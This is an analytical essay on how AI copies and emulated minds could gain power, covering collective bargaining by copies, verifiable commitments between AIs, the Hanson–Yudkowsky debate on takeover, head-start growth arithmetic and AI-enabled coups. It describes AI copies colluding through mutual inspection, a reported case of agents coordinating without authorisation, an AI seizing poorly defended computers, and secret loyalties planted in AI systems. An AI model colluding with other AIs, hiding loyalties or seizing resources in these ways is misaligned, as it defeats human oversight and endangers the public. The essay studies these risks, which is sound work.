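Even inside one firm, AI copies have much more power if they bargain as a group than if they bargain separately. The firm in the earlier example makes 20 units an hour with 40 machines and ten workers. If one worker leaves, output falls to about 19, so a copy bargaining alone can threaten the firm with a loss of only about 1 unit an hour. Ten copies bargaining as a group can threaten to leave together, which would reduce output to zero.

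The threat is weaker if the firm can quickly hire copies of someone else. If a developer decides what the copies do, the developer has the bargaining power.

Hanson expects copies of the same person to stick together. In *The Age of Em*, he predicts that most ems will be copies of fewer than a thousand humans, those whose minds best suit em work. Each person's copies form a clan. They know each other's habits and weaknesses better than siblings do, so he expects ems to trust their clans more than people trust their families. He also expects clans to play a large part in finance, law and politics, but he still expects many clans to compete with each other.

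*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) examines evolutionary pressures that would favour groups of related ems whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Copying greatly reduces what an em loses by such a sacrifice. An em that saves a copy of itself in the morning and agrees to be deleted in the evening loses one day of experience, at least if it regards the saved copy as itself. A group of such ems could take risks that other workers would refuse, and outsiders would have trouble intimidating its members. Shulman thought these superorganisms might override human values but could also help solve global coordination problems.

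Hanson's reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, treats the paper as a supporting argument for the view that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. But superorganisms don't by themselves lead to a single ruler. Several could compete, as states do, and each would still have reasons to want a common law.

A shared origin does not guarantee shared aims either. If a greedy man makes a copy of himself, each will want the inheritance for himself. They can predict each other well, but this won't stop them from fighting over it. To cooperate, copies have to care about the group or be able to make binding commitments.

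Agents with readable minds could commit themselves in ways that people cannot. Suppose two AIs are deciding whether to disarm. If both disarm, each gets a payoff of 3, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one disarms, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. If they meet only once and neither can read the other's mind, each does better by staying armed, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1.

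Now suppose each can inspect the procedure the other will use to decide. Either can adopt the rule "disarm if the other has this same rule, and otherwise stay armed". If both adopt it, both disarm and get 3. Neither gains by secretly planning to stay armed, because the other would see the plan and stay armed too. Copies of the same AI would find this easiest, since each would know what to look for. But each AI would still have to prove that it will use the procedure it displays and that it can't change that procedure after the inspection.

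The ability to verify that other AIs will keep a bargain could make large wars between AIs less likely. It could also make conspiracies easier, because human conspiracies often fail when somebody talks or loses their nerve. A thousand inspectors who can all verify each other's loyalty to a corrupt bargain provide no more protection than one. METR (August 2026) has documented AI agents of a single developer coordinating without authorisation.

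A growth model of independent, opaque agents excludes these possibilities by assumption. Each worker accepts the market wage, and the model has no variable for how correlated workers' decisions are. These assumptions do little harm to a forecast of output, but they leave out much of what would determine who holds power.

### Workers, shareholders and speed

In a June 2016 review of *The Age of Em* on Econlib, Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, argued that Hanson made the em economy sound more alarming for humans than it would be. He objected to Hanson's description of humans as marginalised, because in Hanson's scenario they own much of the economy and live off their investments. He said nobody would call foragers and subsistence farmers marginal if they owned 90% of the industrial world's financial assets and housing, even if none of them ever ran a company. Caplan concluded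 that ems would dominate humans no more than ordinary employees dominate shareholders.

The comparison depends on how much control shareholders have. Hanson made this point in the comments under the review, asking a reader to consider how little stockholders control public companies today. Shareholders get their dividends because managers, auditors and courts respect their claims. In an em economy, ems would do most of these jobs, so human owners would have to rely on them to enforce human property rights. The comparison therefore assumes the institutional stability that Yudkowsky doubted.

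Caplan also argued against his own reassurance, and this argument depends on the ems' speed. Ems live through millennia in a single human year. He calculated that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance per human year would be around 40%.

That figure corresponds to about a hundred generations a year. Hanson estimates that the most common em speed is a thousand times human speed. At that speed, if a generation lasts 25 years of the ems' own time, 40 generations pass in a calendar year. The annual risk is 18%, and the ten-year risk is 87%. If a thousand times as many ems did the same work at human speed, the annual risk would be 0.02%. The two economies have the same effective labour and could have the same output, but humans are far safer in the second.

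The calculation assumes that the danger accumulates with the time ems experience. This is plausible if the danger comes from changing ideas, such as new generations of ems forgetting why their ancestors respected human property. It is less plausible if a seizure requires a physical opportunity, such as a war or the loss of a power station, because faster thinking does not make these events happen proportionally more often. The risk could also change from one generation to the next. Institutions that have survived a thousand years of em time might be very stable, though nobody has evidence about this.

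Caplan ultimately thought that ems would not threaten humans, even in the long run, because employers would copy docile people. Firms in Hanson's scenario can choose a few humans out of billions, and Caplan expected them to choose humble workaholics who serve without complaint. But such ems would also carry out harmful orders more readily than ordinary employees, so the danger would come from whoever commands them rather than from the ems themselves.

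### One very fast boss

Hanson expects speed to concentrate that command. In his scenario, managers run faster than their staff, and one very fast em might fill the top thousand or more management jobs in a large organisation.

Suppose a firm has 10,000 workers and each manager can supervise ten people. The firm needs 1,000 front-line managers, 100 managers above them, ten above those and one at the top, for a total of 1,111. If the cost of thinking is proportional to speed, one em running 1,111 times as fast as these managers could do all of their jobs for the same hardware bill. The two arrangements are identical in a model that measures only effective labour. But under the second, only one manager could refuse an order, warn the owners or testify in court, instead of 1,111.

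Such a boss would find most of the firm unbearably slow, since an hour's wait for a worker's answer would feel like 46 days. If subordinates moved to faster hardware for a meeting, a conversation with the boss that felt like half an hour could take less than two seconds of clock time.

He expects the boss to be rich as well. Fast ems have some choice in how they use their time, and that time is worth more, so a single fast boss could afford to own a larger part of the firm. This would reduce the usual conflict between owners and managers, but it would also remove one of the few outside checks on the boss.

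Readable minds could strengthen the hierarchy further. Hanson suggests that subordinates might have to let the boss read their emotional expressions directly from their hardware, while the boss hid its own feelings. In the disarmament example, inspection was mutual and helped both sides. If only the boss can inspect, it can identify opponents before they act, while subordinates learn nothing about its intentions.

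The boss's speed would also make succession a problem. The boss would gain two centuries of experience in roughly 66 days and would then need a replacement. The obvious successor is a younger copy of the same em, so the firm would change its chief executive every two months while the same clan stayed in charge. Human shareholders who met once a year would face a new boss each time, with several other copies having held the job since the last meeting.

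This concentration could be limited because one mind has a narrower range of skills than a thousand, and its mistakes affect the whole firm. Signal delays and the price of speed would be further disadvantages of a single fast boss. Hanson's prediction follows from his cost curve, and no existing organisation has tested it.

### What a head start is worth

An organisation can also gain power by starting to grow before its rivals. Suppose two projects are equally large and will grow equally fast, but one begins six months earlier, and neither learns anything from the other. Once both are growing, the leader stays ahead by a constant factor:

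lead factor = 2^(head start ÷ doubling time)

| Doubling time | Factor after a one-month head start | Factor after a six-month head start | Leader's share of the two projects' total after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 years | 1.004 | 1.02 | 51% |
| 18 months | 1.04 | 1.26 | 56% |
| 3 months | 1.26 | 4 | 80% |
| 1 month | 2 | 64 | 98% |

At today's rate of growth, a six-month head start hardly matters. With the 18-month doubling time from Hanson's 1998 model, it gives the leader a clear advantage but not control. With the one-month doubling time from *The Age of Em*, it is nearly decisive. Hanson makes a similar forecast in a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*. He expects a transition sometime in the next few centuries, after which the economy may double every few months or faster.

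A project that starts small needs a longer lead. One with 1% of the world's productive capacity has to double between six and seven times to match the other 99%, if everyone else stands still. That takes less than seven months if it doubles every month, and about ten years if it doubles every 18 months. Rivals and governments would probably notice a project that outgrew everyone else for ten years, but they might not react in time to one that needed only seven months.

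The formula does not include the cause of fast growth. If a project keeps its gains to itself, human-like copies that make the economy double every month can give it as much power as faster or smarter minds would. So assuming that AIs think no faster than people is not enough to rule out a takeover.

Suppose next that rivals can copy every improvement after a delay. The leader then stays ahead only by the growth that takes place during the delay, so its lead depends on how long copying takes compared with the time the economy takes to double. If the economy doubles every month, a six-month delay keeps the leader 64 times as large as its followers, while a six-day delay keeps it only about 15% larger.

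How long followers take to copy the leader's products depends on whether AI provides more workers or faster minds. If every competitor has fast minds, followers can study those products quickly, and the delay shrinks along with the doubling time. If growth comes from a vast number of workers at human speed, investigations that require many steps in sequence will take about as long as they do now. The doubling time could then fall to a month while copying still took six months. An economy of human-speed copies could therefore concentrate power more than one where everyone has fast minds. Power would be most concentrated if only the leader had fast minds, because human engineers might need months to copy what the leader had developed in days.

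### Why the gains might spread

Hanson doubted a takeover mainly because he thought real projects cannot keep most of their gains private. In November 2008 he imagined a company called UberTool, which secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what evidence would persuade an investor that this could work.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, a computer scientist who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would improve each other. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents to a thousand computer professionals. The team had a large head start in the most powerful technology of the century, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson inferred that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large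 ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson then listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead, using makers of lawnmowers or mobile phones as examples. Leads grow when earlier wins bring more resources, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. They shrink when information leaks, when competitors share standards, and when firms need inputs from each other. They matter less when firms own large shares in each other, because the losers then share the winner's profits. Some early innovations had a single winner, and one form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth. Farming and industry spread much more widely, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

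Trade gives another reason. A project that buys its chips, electricity and equipment from other firms makes those firms richer as it grows. If it tried to make everything itself, it would lose the benefits of specialisation. Hanson granted that small self-sufficient groups are becoming more capable, but so are groups of the same size that trade with the rest of the world, and the trading groups remain far ahead.

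Hanson distinguished an AI's architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, from its content, meaning its many small, modular features. If AIs improve mostly by accumulating content that fits common standards, all projects can draw on each other's work. The AI industry might then grow very fast without any one project getting far ahead. He calculated that twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would improve it about a millionfold, and he thought even this would be nowhere near enough for the takeover Yudkowsky described.

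He gave more evidence for small steps in the 2019 interview with AI Impacts. Citations to academic papers have about the same distribution in every field, and the few most-cited papers receive a fairly small fraction of the total. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly in speed and energy efficiency. He admitted that AlphaGo, the program that beat leading players of the board game Go, was a larger jump than steady progress would produce, but thought it was in line with earlier jumps in computing.

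These examples are weaker evidence about power than about progress. An industry-wide trend can be smooth even when the leader is far ahead of the rest, because the trend includes only the best product at each date. And as the table shows, small steps can add up to a large lead if they come quickly and stay private.

### Why the gains might stay local

Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on Hanson's list and added several of his own. The most important was what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a resource for further improvement. Engelbart's tools helped his team a little but left their brains the same, whereas an AI could produce a better AI. Yudkowsky thought that recursivity, together with the advantage that earlier wins bring, explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

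He also expected AI designs to differ more from one another than lawnmowers do, making it harder for one project to use another's improvements. Some resources can have only one owner at a time. For example, an AI that took over all the poorly defended computers on the internet could then defend them against other AIs. Competitors also share less when their values differ or when they believe the first to finish will win everything. Engelbart could share the mouse with fellow scientists because none of them expected it to decide the future of the world.

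Hanson found it implausible that an AI nobody had noticed could take over the world within a few weeks. Yudkowsky answered that a week only sounds short to a human, because processors can take so many consecutive steps in that time. This is a reasonable warning about human intuitions of time, but it does not show that the AI could do without factories, experiments or suppliers. Hanson expected the gains to spread mainly because an AI would need these.

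Yudkowsky also thought that a mind more powerful than any other might not kill anyone or tell people what to do, if it had good values. He wanted to make sure that the winner was benevolent, whereas Hanson wanted to prevent large leads. Economic models are better suited to Hanson's approach, because they can represent the size of a lead but not what the leader wants.

Current AI has some features that each of them expected. Language models can learn from text that other models have written, even when their internal designs differ, so useful content passes between rival systems fairly easily. Developers also hire each other's staff and buy chips from the same suppliers. But companies keep the weights of their best models secret and can use a new model in their own research before they sell it.

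So far, followers have stayed fairly close behind. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that models whose weights anyone can download lagged the best models by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. These figures come from tests of released models, so we can infer little from them about secret ones. A follower with similar scores may also have far fewer chips to run its models on.

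If output doubled every 16 years, a leader would produce only 1.03 times as much as a rival seven months behind, but if output doubled every month, it would produce 128 times as much. The recent record therefore shows that rivals can usually catch up at current rates of progress, but it is much less reassuring about a period of very fast growth, unless rivals also catch up faster.

### Coups with a loyal workforce

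A project could take control of a country without outgrowing the whole world. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, April 2025) describes how a small group could use AI to seize power. Historically, seizing power required the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, officials and police officers, and a plot could fail if too many of them refused. If AI workers can do these jobs, a leader may no longer need anyone's consent.

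The report identifies three sources of danger. A head of state or company chief could openly deploy AI systems loyal to them personally instead of to the law. Somebody could also build secret loyalties into AI systems, which would then appear to serve their users until the coup. If those systems help to develop later ones, they might pass the loyalty on. Finally, a few people could get exclusive access to the most capable AI. The leaders of a laboratory, for example, might put a huge number of copies to work on strategy, hacking or weapons while everyone else had only weaker models.

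None of these dangers requires AI that thinks faster than people or is smarter than the smartest of them. Enough AI workers of ordinary ability could be sufficient, if they could do the jobs a government depends on and were certain to obey. Greater speed and ability would still help the plotters, especially if no one else had access to such AI, because they could act before others could respond.

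An economic model that records only each AI's output and price leaves out loyalty, which depends on how the AI's mind works. An AI official that obeys the constitution and one that secretly obeys the president do the same work at the same cost until the president's orders conflict with the constitution. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want developers to design AI systems to refuse to help with coups, to let outsiders check them for secret loyalties, and to share powerful capabilities among several institutions rather than one small group.

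The argument concerns a future in which AI can replace most of the people a coup requires. Today's systems can't hold a building or arrest members of parliament, and a government that automated its army slowly would have time to add safeguards. The risk would grow sharply if a state replaced its soldiers and officials quickly, during a crisis or a race with a rival.

Sharing access may also protect less than it seems to. If the army, the police and the courts all used copies of one model, a secret loyalty in that model could affect all three, even if each institution believed it controlled its own workers. Buying from several developers would make such a plot harder, unless the developers had used the same compromised system to help train their models.
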